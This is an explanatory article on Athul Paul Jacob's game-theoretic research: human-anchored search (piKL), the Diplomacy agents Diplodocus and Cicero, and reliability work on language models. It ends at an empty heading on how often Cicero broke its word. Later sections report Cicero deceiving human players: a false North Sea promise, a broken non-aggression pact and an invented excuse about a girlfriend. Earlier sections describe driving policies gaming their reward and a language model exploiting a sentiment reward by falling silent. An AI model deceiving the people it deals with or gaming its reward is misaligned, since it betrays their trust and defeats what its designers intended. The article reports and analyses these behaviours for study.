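# Athul Paul Jacob's use of game theory to make agents and language models human-compatible and truthful

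## Jacob's research question and the game theory it uses

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. Athul Paul Jacob, a computer scientist who received his doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2024, has worked with co-authors to apply it to AI agents that play strategy games with people and to language models that answer questions. The work began with the problem that the usual way to make a game-playing agent strong tends to make it play unlike people, while the usual way to make it play like people tends to leave it weak.

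Both methods produce a policy, which is a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. When another car is already at a junction, for example, a driver's policy might be to wait with probability 0.9 and go with probability 0.1. In imitation learning, developers train the policy to predict what people did in recorded examples. If drivers in the recordings waited nine times out of ten, the trained policy waits about that often. In self-play, the agent learns without recordings by playing repeatedly against copies of itself and shifting towards whatever earns it more reward.

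*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates a problem with self-play using the example of self-driving cars at a four-way stop. By American convention, the first car to arrive goes first, and in a tie the car on the right goes. Cars that had learned only from copies of themselves might follow a different rule, such as north–south traffic always going first. This rule would work among those cars, but it could be dangerous when one of them meets a human driver who arrived first and expects to go.

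In 2021 this was only an illustration, but researchers on self-driving cars have since encountered the problem in simulation. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, report that pure self-play can produce driving conventions that are effective but incompatible with people. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies for the streets of Tartu, Estonia, trained without human driving data. They negotiated intersections without collisions and almost always turned from the correct lane, but they disregarded stop signs and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. Over-reliance on cooperation is about what one would expect from a policy trained only with copies of itself. The disregard for stop signs is weaker evidence, because the same policies also learned to game their reward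 at traffic lights, and a badly designed reward could explain both.

A little human data seems to help. Cornelisse and colleagues used 30 minutes of human driving to bring the self-play policy closer to human behaviour. The resulting policy coordinated with human trajectories held out from training, though these were recordings, so no live driver reacted to the car. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a large reference model of human driving for a similar purpose. Jacob and his co-authors had earlier tried the same general idea on board games.

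Models that only imitate strong players tend to play worse than those players. In chess the standard example is Maia, a set of neural networks trained to predict the moves of online players in different rating bands, using roughly 10 million games per band. The strongest network, trained on players rated 1900 to 1999, plays clearly below that band's average in all but the very fastest games, according to Jacob and colleagues. In Go, programs that imitated top experts had not got past the middle of the expert range. The weakest Maia models appear to play better than the people they imitate, since predicting the most common move averages away each person's odd mistakes. But from one band to the next, the models improve much more slowly than the players do. This is probably because strong players choose moves by looking several moves ahead, while a network that only predicts the move doesn't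 look ahead.

### Jacob's work and his stated aims

Jacob worked on the problem at Meta AI Research, where he helped build agents for Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of alliances and betrayals, and at MIT, where the computer scientist Jacob Andreas supervised his doctorate. His master's thesis, *Learning Effective and Human-like Policies for Strategic, Multi-Agent Games* (2022), which Andreas advised with Noam Brown of Meta, already describes the problem in these terms.

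Jacob's doctoral thesis of September 2024, *Building Strategic AI Agents for Human-centric Multi-agent Systems*, has three parts. The first is about modelling people. It includes piKL, an algorithm that searches for strong moves while penalizing departures from human play, and a study of a real-time strategy game in which an instructor agent writes orders in English and an executor agent carries them out. Earlier researchers had found that such pairs drift away from the ordinary meanings of words, a problem like the one at the four-way stop. The study trained the agents on several tasks at once to counter this drift. It didn't use a penalty like piKL's, so it shares the thesis's problem but not its main method.

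Part two covers two Diplomacy agents: Diplodocus, which plays without negotiation, and Cicero, which also talks to the other players. In part three, which is about language, one chapter, Regularized Conventions, models how listeners understand more than a phrase's literal meaning. Another presents equilibrium-ranking, a method that chooses among a language model's candidate answers through a game between two uses of the model.

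"Research program" is a convenient label for a common thread in joint papers, some of which other people started or led. According to the piKL paper's list of contributions, Brown initiated the project, Gabriele Farina was the main formulator of the algorithm and handled all the theory, David Wu was the primary researcher for chess and Go, and Jacob was the primary researcher for the new algorithm and its use in Diplomacy. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues wrote the Diplodocus paper, on which Jacob is fifth of eight authors. Farina and Andreas also worked on the language-model research, along with Yikang Shen of the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab.

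Jacob's move from Diplomacy to language models grew out of Cicero. He told Quanta Magazine, in *Game Theory Can Make AI More Correct and Efficient* (2024), that the Meta team had wanted the best language model it could get for playing the game. He began to wonder whether one could instead design a game to get better answers from a language model, and he took up that question at MIT in 2023.

In *Reasoning and reliability in AI*, a January 2024 MIT EECS article on students at the MIT-IBM lab, Jacob said he was interested in understanding how humans behave and in using that understanding to build better AI systems. The game Diplomacy appealed to him because a player has to build trust through language, and because human opponents sometimes act irrationally, which makes them hard to model.

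Three months later he described a more concrete use for models of human behaviour. If an AI agent can tell from a person's past choices that they are about to make a mistake, he said in MIT News' *To build a better AI helper, start by modeling the irrational behavior of humans* (2024), it could step in and offer a better option, or adapt to that person's weaknesses. He was discussing a paper he wrote with Andreas and Abhishek Gupta of the University of Washington. Their method runs a problem-solving algorithm, records the decision it would make after each step, and finds the step at which its decisions best match a given person's. The number of steps estimates how far ahead the person plans. In tasks involving chess moves, navigation routes and the meaning of verbal cues, the method predicted people's behaviour as well as or better than a popular alternative. Unlike his game-theoretic work,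 it uses neither an anchor in human play nor an equilibrium, but it has the same aim.

Jacob spoke about his language-model work in MIT News' *Using ideas from game theory to improve the reliability of language models* (2024). He talked about making models "more reliable and consistent" and said the attempt to combine strategic decision-making with language generation was still at an early stage.

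Jacob is now co-founder and chief AI officer of Percepta, according to the byline of his *Shaping the frontier of decision-making* (10 November 2026). Percepta, which is owned by the investment firm General Catalyst, puts AI to work inside large organisations. When the company launched, General Catalyst's *Unveiling Percepta* (2025) named him and Constantinos Daskalakis as heads of its research lab and listed game theory among the lab's methods. Daskalakis had sat on Jacob's thesis committee at MIT CSAIL. In Percepta's *Field Notes* (2026), the summary of a March post by Jacob describes systems that learn and improve through deployment, on the ground that real decisions demand more than benchmarks.

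Jacob's public statements concern reliability and working with people. "Human-compatible" should therefore be read here as meaning that people can predict an agent and coordinate with it, and "truthful" as meaning that a language model gives correct answers more often.

### Why an equilibrium does not settle the convention

A game much smaller than Diplomacy can show how self-play goes wrong. Two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each keeps left or right. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass safely and each scores 1; otherwise, each scores 0.

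| | Driver B keeps left | Driver B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Driver A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Both drivers keeping left is a Nash equilibrium, since either would drop from 1 to 0 by switching alone. Both keeping right is another. In a third, which is worse for both, each driver tosses a coin and they pass safely only half the time. Drivers in Britain keep left and drivers in France keep right, though the payoffs favour neither side. A car that always keeps left is playing its part of an equilibrium correctly, but it scores 0 every time on a French road.

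Chess and Go do not have this difficulty when the goal is only to win. They are two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In such a game, any equilibrium policy guarantees a player a certain result on average, whatever the opponent does, so it doesn't matter which equilibrium self-play finds. Diplomacy has seven players who can help or hurt one another, so an equilibrium policy no longer gives that guarantee. Jacob and colleagues cite an early attempt to improve a Diplomacy agent that had learned by imitation, in which further training by reinforcement learning (trial and error for reward) led to a breakdown in cooperation.

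One family of methods for finding an equilibrium is regret minimisation, in which players play repeatedly and each adjusts so that, on average, no fixed action would have done much better. Hedge, the algorithm on which piKL builds, keeps a running total for each action of how much more that action would have earned than the player's policy did. This total is the action's regret. Hedge then plays each action with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its regret.

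Suppose driver A starts out equally likely to keep left or right and meets a car that keeps right. Keeping right would have earned 1, keeping left would have earned 0, and A's policy earned 0.5 on average. The regret is therefore +0.5 for right and −0.5 for left, and A now keeps right with probability 0.73. That probability rises to 0.88 after a second car that keeps right and to 0.95 after a third.

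When two copies of this learner play each other, their first few moves are random. If both happen to go right, each becomes more likely to go right again, and they settle on the right. If both happen to go left, they settle on the left. Over many runs, about half would finish on each side. Every run succeeds by the standard of self-play, but half produce a car that would drive on the wrong side of the road in France. More computing power would not change this, because the game contains no information about which side people drive on. The mathematical guarantee is also weaker outside two-player zero-sum games. In other games, Hedge converges only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play from which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action.

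The same ambiguity affects messages. In a signalling game, one player knows a fact and sends a message, and another must infer the fact from the message. For example, a driver at a one-lane bridge might flash the headlights, which means "go ahead" in some places and "I'm coming through" in others. If both drivers score whenever the second reads the first correctly, agreeing on either meaning is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for the first driver to flash at random and the second to ignore the flashes, though this communicates nothing. The game Jacob later built for language models is a signalling game. Quanta Magazine notes that its two players could score points by agreeing on a totally wrong answer if nothing held them to what the model had already learned.

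Recordings of human drivers would settle which side of the road to use. What a designer needs is a way to bring that evidence into the game without giving up the search for good moves, and for this Jacob and his co-authors use the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a policy π and a reference policy τ it is

D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) · log [π(a) / τ(a)],

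where the sum runs over all actions a. Say that drivers in the recordings kept right 90% of the time. With natural logarithms, a policy that copies them exactly has a divergence of 0. Always keeping right comes to 0.11, tossing a coin to 0.51 and always keeping left to 2.30. The measure is not symmetric: swap the coin-toss policy and the reference, and 0.51 becomes 0.37. It also becomes infinite if the policy uses an action to which the reference gives no chance at all.

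Subtracting a multiple of this divergence from each driver's score penalizes keeping left more than keeping right, but does not always eliminate the left-hand convention. In this example, if the multiple is below about 0.18, two drivers who both nearly always keep left still have no reason to change, because the risk of a crash outweighs the penalty. Above that value, only the right-hand convention survives.

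## Searching for strong moves while staying close to human play

piKL is the algorithm that Jacob and colleagues built around this penalty. It keeps the rules of the game and changes what each player tries to maximise. Let u(π) be the reward that a player can expect from policy π, given what the others do, and let τ be the anchor policy, here a policy trained to imitate people. The player's payoff becomes

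u(π) − λ · D(π ‖ τ),

where λ (lambda) is the weight on the divergence. With λ at zero this is the original game. As λ grows, the player gives up more reward to stay near human play.

The algorithm repeats the game many times in simulation. In each round every player draws an action from its current policy and sees what the others drew. For each of its own actions a, it then adds to a running total V(a) the reward that a would have earned against those draws. In round t it plays a with a probability proportional to

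exp { [η · V(a) + t · λ · η · log τ(a)] / (1 + t · λ · η) },

where η (eta) is a learning rate. The square bracket combines how well the action has done so far with how likely a person would be to choose it. If λ is zero the human term drops out and what remains is Hedge. (Hedge's regrets differ from V(a) only by an amount common to all actions, which doesn't affect the probabilities.) After many rounds the 1 in the denominator stops mattering, and the expression approaches the anchor probability times *e* raised to the power of the action's average reward divided by λ. The agent finally plays the average of its policies over all the rounds.

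The effect of λ is easiest to see against an opponent whose strategy never changes. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives 0, but people choose A only 20% of the time. The best policy gives each action a probability proportional to τ(a) · exp(reward / λ), a formula that *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives for language models. The odds of A against B are 1 to 4 in human play, and the formula multiplies them by *e* to the power 1/λ.

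| λ | Probability of A | Divergence from the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 0.0008 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 1.61 |

An action that has zero probability under the anchor keeps zero probability, whatever its reward. The effect of λ also depends on the size of the rewards. If the reward for A were 10, a λ of 10 would have the same effect as a λ of 1 does here. In the Bayesian reading in the paper's title, the anchor is a starting belief about what a good player does, and the rewards are evidence for revising it.

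When the opponents also adapt, the formula still gives the best reply to them, but there may be more than one set of strategies that are all best replies to each other. On the narrow road, the left-hand convention persisted as long as λ was below about 0.18.

### What the guarantees cover

Whatever the opponents do, a piKL player's total regret under the penalized payoff grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so its regret per round shrinks towards zero. Jacob and colleagues use this to show that, in the long run, the divergence of the player's average policy from the anchor is at most the range of possible rewards divided by λ.

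In the example above the range is 1, so the limits are 0.1, 1 and 10. The actual divergences are much smaller, and the limit of 10 rules out no policy, because always playing A, the most extreme policy available, has a divergence of only 1.61 from the anchor. The Diplomacy experiments had scores between 0 and 1 and included λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, which give limits of 10 and 1,000. At those settings the theorem guarantees very little, so only measurement could show whether the agent stayed close to human play.

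Another theorem, about strength, shows that in two-player zero-sum games the average policies approach an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original game. Neither player could gain more than λβ by switching policies, where β is the logarithm of 1 divided by the anchor's smallest probability. If the anchor gives its least likely action a 1% chance, β is about 4.6, so a player could gain at most 0.005 when λ is 0.001 and 0.46 when λ is 0.1. Raising λ therefore strengthens the earlier theorem's guarantee of closeness to human play but weakens this guarantee of closeness to equilibrium.

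For seven-player Diplomacy, the guarantee is only a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker condition in which the players' moves may be linked but no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed action. On the narrow road, a single coin toss that sends both drivers to their own left or both to their own right produces such an equilibrium. The drivers always pass safely, while a driver who committed to the left would meet the other car head-on half the time.

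The agent, however, keeps only its own average policy from the simulation. In the driving example, it would toss a coin independently of the other driver, and the two would again get past each other only half the time. The guarantee therefore doesn't show that a piKL policy is a good reply to six other Diplomacy players, and the case for using it there rests on experiments.

### Results in chess, Go and Diplomacy

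The chess and Go experiments used Monte Carlo tree search, the standard method in those games, instead of piKL. The search explores one line of play at a time and favours moves that have scored well so far or that a policy network rates as likely. Earlier researchers had shown that it approximately solves the same trade-off between reward and divergence, though with the two policies in the divergence swapped. Jacob and colleagues used a human-imitation network as the policy network and varied the constant that sets its influence.

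With 50 simulated lines per move, the search raised the accuracy of Maia1900, the strongest of the Maia networks, at predicting human chess moves from 53.2% to 54.3%. On professional Go games, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. These gains are small but well above the standard error of about 0.1 points. At the same settings, the searching agent beat the network without search in about 88% of games in both chess and Go, so it played better without becoming worse at predicting human moves. With too little weight on the human policy, accuracy fell below that of imitation alone, to 52.4% in chess. That probably explains why earlier researchers, who had used a standard engine's settings, found that search made prediction worse.

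The pattern of gains from search supports the idea that strong players look ahead. Search added only 0.2 points for players rated around 1100. For those rated around 1900, it added 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 points in the slowest games tested, though the last figure has a standard error of about 0.6.

Jacob and colleagues tested piKL in no-press Diplomacy, the version without negotiation. On each turn, the agent took up to 30 likely actions for each player from the imitation policy, and a value network trained on human games estimated the value of each combination of actions. The agent then ran piKL on this one-turn game. The researchers measured how well it predicted the moves in 226 human games and how strongly it played across 700 games against six copies of the imitation policy.

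At λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. At λ = 0.001, it beat unregularised search by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy. A little human influence made the agent stronger, probably because piKL applies the penalty to all seven players. The agent therefore plans against opponents who behave roughly as people do, and its opponents here were imitations of people.

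In another experiment, the researchers filled the seven seats at random from a pool of eight programs, some human-like and some based on equilibrium search. An equal share would be 14.3%. piKL scored 32.9%, unregularised search 31.3% and imitation 7.9%. piKL's lead over unregularised search is only about one and a half standard errors, so the result is much stronger evidence for the value of search than for the value of the anchor. Even the unregularised agent chose among moves that the imitation policy had proposed and judged them with a network trained on human games. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the penalty, but it can't show how an agent without any human data would have done. Tree search had predicted human moves better than imitation in chess and Go, but piKL did not clearly do so in Diplomacy. No people played in any of these Diplomacy games; Diplodocus and Cicero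 were later tested against people.

### Modelling how far people look ahead

If the anchor gives every action equal probability, the formula for the best policy becomes the Boltzmann model, a common account of human error in which people are more likely to choose better actions. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) object in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* that the probability of a mistake in this model depends only on how much value it loses, not on how hard it was to avoid. A chess player may always find a winning move that takes two moves of calculation to see, but miss an equally valuable one that takes six.

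Their alternative infers a player's search budget from past choices. Jacob was discussing this method when he spoke of an assistant that steps in before a person errs. In chess, it predicted 44.17% of moves, compared with 42.06% for imitation and 43.77% for a version that instead varied how heavily the player relies on the prior policy. The inferred budget rose with the player's rating and with the time allowed. In a game in which people describe colours to a partner, the method predicted about as well as the Boltzmann model, and worse in one comparison, so its advantage there is what researchers can learn about the players from the inferred budgets.

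In a later chess study that did involve people, *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a model called Allie on 91 million online games to predict a player's next move, the time spent on it and the result of the game. Allie then searches in proportion to the time a person would probably spend thinking. Over 7,483 games with 2,412 people, its playing strength differed from its opponents' by an average of 49 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 57 to 43. The average difference was 127 points without search and 80 with a fixed amount of search. Search mattered most against players rated around 2500, where it raised Allie's performance from 2136 to 2528.

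Search only slightly improved Allie's accuracy at predicting human moves, from 55.7% to 55.9% overall, with the improvement among players rated 2300 and above. Many players liked Allie's style, though they knew they were facing a program, and several complained of blunders late in the game. The study is good evidence that search on top of a human model can match a person's strength, but weaker evidence on whether people can tell the result from a human opponent.

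### Inherited faults and misleading closeness

A policy trained to imitate people learns their mistakes along with their conventions. Search anchored to that policy shifts the odds towards actions with higher reward, so it can remove a blunder that loses games. When two actions have the same reward, their relative odds stay exactly as they were in the imitation policy. The anchor therefore preserves conventions such as which side of the road to drive on, but also any bad habit that doesn't affect the reward.

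In practice, the reward does correct many of the anchor's mistakes. Cornelisse and colleagues trained driving policies with a penalty of this kind, and the policies substantially outperformed their anchors, although the researchers say they do not know exactly how the correction happens. A designer can also lower λ, but the policy then loses some of the conventions.

An anchor can also be too confident. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes an experiment with a reference policy whose typical action earned 60% of the best possible return. As the researchers narrowed the spread of its actions towards zero, the penalty and the training gradients exploded, and learning became unstable or stalled. piKL avoids this instability because its update uses no such gradients. But an overconfident anchor still weakens piKL's near-equilibrium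 guarantee, because β grows without limit as the anchor's smallest probability approaches zero.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) raises a more serious difficulty. The penalty measures distance from a model of people, and a policy can be close to the model but far from the people. Suppose drivers never make a certain maneuver, but a model trained on limited recordings of them gives it a 1% chance because the recordings can't rule it out. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the drivers.

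Their main theorem shows how a reward-seeking agent could exploit that gap. It concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of human behaviour and gives more weight to simpler ones. One explanation is that people will behave as usual until some new event occurs, then pursue the reward by any means. No data from before the event counts against this explanation, so the imitator must keep giving it some weight. When the event occurs, an agent can switch to that behaviour with only a small increase in divergence. The limit on that increase depends on how simple the event and the goal are to describe, and it grows extremely slowly with more training data.

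Cohen and colleagues also looked for the effect in a language model, Mixtral. It played both a student and a teacher, and they trained the teacher to earn reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies. They first tried a fixed penalty weight, as in piKL, but could not tune it because either the reward outweighed the penalty or the agent learned nothing. They then capped the total divergence for a whole conversation at 10 or 20. With a cap of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student's empty replies counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and once the teacher had fallen silent, staying silent added almost nothing to the divergence. Another language model judged the untrained teacher better than the trained one in 89% of comparisons. Even a divergence of 10 corresponds to behaviour with a chance of about 1 in 22,000, and the researchers doubt that as many as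 1 in 22,000 real teachers answer a student with repeated silence.

As a remedy, the researchers propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to it. The leftover probability is the chance that the imitator asks a person for help instead. With high probability, an agent that stayed close to this imitator would stay at least as close to the person being imitated. Nobody yet knows how to compute the imitator efficiently. The researchers also acknowledge that their theorem describes an idealised learner and that the experiment supports only parts of the argument.

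The best defense of piKL is that the danger comes from a reward that differs from what the designer wants. In chess and Diplomacy, the reward is the result of the game and the anchor is there to help the agent predict and coordinate, so a very high reward is no cause for alarm. This defense fails for tasks where the reward, such as the sentiment score, is only a stand-in for a good outcome. Cohen and colleagues do not conclude that KL divergence is the wrong measure, and they show that total variation distance, an obvious alternative, does worse. Even when the anchor is perfect, total variation distance raises the probability only of actions that are best for the flawed reward.

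### Whether an agent needs an anchor at all

The strongest evidence that human data may not be necessary comes from driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a policy over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres without human data. It beat the previous best results in recorded traffic scenes and averaged 17.5 years of simulated driving between incidents. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, extended the approach to policies that work from camera images. Their planner never trained on human trajectories, yet it scored 38.5 on a photorealistic driving benchmark, while the best rival that did scored 38.1.

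A defender of anchors can answer that human knowledge still enters these systems through the reward. Cornelisse and colleagues count nine separately tuned reward terms in the 2025 system, along with several techniques for randomising the training conditions. Rowe and colleagues trained a teacher policy on a similar mix of reward terms, with terms for collisions, leaving the road and comfort. Such results are also hard to repeat. The policies for Tartu in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* came from an attempt to reproduce the 2025 system with public software, but they performed worse.

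Cornelisse and colleagues tested the effect of adding an anchor when the only rewards were +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Driving among recorded human drivers, a policy trained by pure self-play caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes. An anchor trained on 30 minutes of human driving cut this to 0.7%, and one trained on three hours cut it to 0.6%. A model trained mainly by imitation, on 52 days of driving, caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes. The anchored policy also drove more slowly, and 2% of the collisions it caused were severe, compared with 23% for pure self-play.

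The anchored policy left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes compared with 0.6%. Ten minutes of data was too little, since total collisions rose. On the 200 hardest scenes, the anchored policy's rate of at-fault collisions rose again to between 2.1% and 2.8%, though it still did better than the alternatives. The comparison was also with self-play on the bare reward, not with the carefully engineered 2025 system. An anchor therefore looks like an easier alternative to writing human conventions into the reward by hand, and most useful where nobody can list those conventions in advance. In Diplomacy, these include when to trust an ally and when to retaliate.

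## Diplodocus and Cicero in games with people

In Diplomacy, seven players act as European powers in 1901 and compete for 34 supply centres. Each turn, every player writes one order for each army or fleet: hold, move to a neighbouring region, support another unit or, for a fleet, carry an army across water. All orders take effect simultaneously. If two equally supported units try to enter a region, neither gets in, so a player who works alone rarely makes progress and has to ask rivals for support. In the full-press game, players negotiate privately in pairs, and their agreements are not binding. A player who holds 18 centres wins outright. Most games end before anyone reaches 18, and each player then usually receives a share of the score proportional to the square of the number of centres they hold, so ten centres earn four times as much as five.

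The shares always add up to the same total, so all the players are rivals, but hardly anyone gets ahead without help from some of the others. An agent therefore needs to predict well what people will do for each other, which it can't learn from self-play alone. DORA, an earlier Meta agent that learned without human data, was superhuman in a two-player version of the game but did poorly in the seven-player version against anyone except copies of itself.

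### Diplodocus

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues wanted to keep self-play but stop it from drifting away from human play. They first changed how piKL models the players. Their version, DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL), replaces the single fixed λ with a new one drawn for each player in every round of the simulation. After the opening turn, λ was equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. Each value represents a type of player, and the lowest represents those who mostly pursue the score.

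Diplodocus plans against this mixture but chooses its own move with λ = 0.0001, so it predicts that other players will play like people but does not have to copy their mistakes.

The researchers also moved the search into training. On each turn of a self-play game, Diplodocus runs DiL-piKL, then adjusts its policy network towards the policies the search reached and its value network towards the scores expected under them. The improved networks guide the next search. The anchor policy stays fixed, so the pull towards human play doesn't fade as the agent gets stronger.

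Starting with networks trained on human games was not enough to keep an agent's play human-like. An agent called DNVI started this way, then learned by self-play with no penalty for departing from human play. It became worse at predicting human moves as training went on, and it scored far lower than Diplodocus against human-like programs.

Four agents played against 62 human participants in a no-press tournament of 200 games, with each agent playing 50. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. An equal share of the score among the seven players was again 14.3%.

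| Agent | Training | Average score (± standard error) | Elo rank among 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Penalised self-play, λ of 0.01 or 0.1 | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Penalised self-play, λ of 0.0001 or 0.1 | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | Best reply to the imitation policy | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The ranking covers participants with at least five games. The highest-ranked person came second, averaging 25% over 13 games. One person averaged 35% over two games and another scored 29% in one game, but they had played too few to be ranked. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues say the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus beats the best human players. They also report that a contractor ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

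DORA finished 14 points behind Diplodocus-High, a gap of nearly three standard errors, while BRBot finished 4 points behind, less than one standard error. The tournament is therefore good evidence for using human data, but weak evidence that penalised self-play uses it better than a simple best reply to an imitation of people. The evidence for penalised self-play comes mainly from games among programs, where the two Diplodocus agents scored 29% and 28% and BRBot scored 18%, each with a standard error of one point. Three expert players reviewed tournament games without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and named one as the agent they would most like to cooperate with. Jacob worked mainly on DiL-piKL and the experiments.

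### One turn of Cicero

Adding conversation brings back the risk that training for reward will change what words mean. In *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) showed that a speaker and a listener who earn reward only for pushing the right button may settle on a code in which "push red" means "push blue". They proved that in a simple signalling game this drift disappears if the listener starts out favouring the ordinary meanings and also serves a second speaker with a different task. The same approach reduced drift in the real-time strategy game from Jacob's thesis.

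Cicero, Meta's full-press agent, does not use reward to train its language model, which learns only to predict human messages. A separate planner decides what Cicero should try to achieve with its messages. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a game in which Cicero, playing France, is stuck in a fight with England. Cicero has proposed a truce, and England agrees to leave the English Channel if the French fleet goes back to the North Atlantic.

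Cicero first uses an imitation model to estimate, from the board and its conversation with England, which orders a person in each seat would give. These estimates are the anchor policies, so England's friendly reply has already changed them. Cicero then runs DiL-piKL separately for itself and each other player, because each pair knows only its own conversation. It estimates an 85% probability that England will withdraw.

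The planner next searches for the French orders with the highest expected score against these predictions, adding a small bonus for orders a person would likely give after the same conversation. Here it pulls the fleet back as agreed and begins to move armies away from the coast. If England had also asked France to leave Kiel and Holland, the planner would have withdrawn the fleet but kept the armies in place, since leaving would have exposed France. If England had instead replied with hostility, Cicero would have predicted a roughly 90% chance of an attack and sent its fleet against Edinburgh.

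The chosen orders become half of an intent. The other half is an action for the recipient, which Cicero selects from those the recipient is likely to take or would benefit from, preferring the one that is best for Cicero. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on almost 13 million messages from 40,408 human games, then writes candidate messages to fit the intent. To train it to do so, the team labelled every training message with the moves it seemed to point to. These labels were predictions from a model trained on conversations that a lie detector had classed as truthful. The team didn't use the moves that players went on to make, because a player might have lied or changed plans.

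Filters then remove bad candidate messages. Sixteen classifiers screen for nonsense, and another check rejects messages that make the intended moves less likely. A further filter estimates how each message would affect the other players and drops messages that would lower the expected score of Cicero's plan, such as those warning the target of an attack. Cicero plans again whenever it sends or receives a message, and it plays its latest plan at the end of the turn.

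The intents made the messages more consistent with the planned moves. In 126 test situations, experts judged 93% of the messages consistent before any filtering, compared with 83% for a version without intents.

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league with five-minute negotiation turns. It averaged 25.8% of the score, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. The website tells users that it takes part in AI research, but nobody told these players that they faced an agent until the study was over. In *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), the team explains that people might have treated Cicero differently if they had known it was an agent. In earlier no-press games, several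 players had tried to identify the agent so they could attack it.

Jacob was one of 26 authors of the Cicero paper and one of 14 marked as equal contributors. Cicero's planner, its predictions of other players and the self-play that trained its value network all use versions of piKL.

### The dispute over honesty

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". One of them, Mike Lewis, went further in a tweet quoted in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*, writing that the team had designed Cicero to "never intentionally backstab".

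Park, Goldstein and colleagues searched the game transcripts for *AI Deception* (2023, published in *Patterns* in 2024) and found cases that fit neither description. In one game Cicero, playing France, arranged with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and once England was convinced, it told Germany they were ready to attack. It won that game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. In another game, playing Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. After a ten-minute system failure, a player asked where it had been, and it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

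The girlfriend reply is the easiest to explain because intents cover only moves. On any other subject, the language model writes what a person might have written.

Cicero breaks promises because of the way it plans. Each message is meant to match the plan when Cicero sends it, but the plan may change after the next message, and Cicero has no step for telling the earlier partner. The filter that protects the plan's expected score would probably block such a warning anyway. Promises about later turns are even less closely tied to a plan, because the planner selects intents only for the current turn and an imitation model fills in the future ones. A promise about next year may therefore never have been based on a plan.

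When a promise falls due, Cicero's only reasons to keep it are the expected score and a bonus for human-like orders, weighted by λ = 0.003. Suppose the imitation model expects a person to keep a certain promise 99% of the time. Breaking it then reduces the bonus by about 0.014 on a score scale from 0 to 1, so a betrayal is worthwhile if it raises Cicero's expected share of the final score by more than 1.4 percentage points. The reduction is smaller where people often betray each other, because the imitation model has learned that habit from human play.

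Before Park and colleagues published, the team had already explained Cicero's broken promises in a Reddit question-and-answer session in December 2022. The team's account, MetaAI_Official, wrote that Cicero may change its planned moves but does not intentionally lie to mislead an opponent. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert and co-author, said in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie* that Cicero played better when it didn't lie, and that the language model had to overcome the amount of lying in its human training data. He said it learned not to volunteer information without a purpose, but usually answered direct questions honestly.

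Park and colleagues reject the idea that a change of mind explains the North Sea case, because Cicero had already planned the attack with Germany when it made its promise to England. *We need to talk about Cicero* concedes that the plan could technically have changed between messages. It still calls it absurd to describe the result as honest, because someone who really changes their mind has reason to tell the other person promptly, and Cicero did not do so.

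We can't tell from the transcript what Cicero planned when it wrote to England, though a log of its intents could show this. Knowing the plan would help more with repairing the system than with judging its effect on the person who relied on the promise. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) judges Cicero by its effect, classing it as deceptive because of what it caused people to accept, while acknowledging that its developers aimed for honesty. According to Taipei Times (2024), when Agence France-Presse asked Meta about the findings of Park and colleagues, the company did not contest them and said that Cicero was purely a research project and that it had no plans to use the work in products.

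### How often Cicero broke its word

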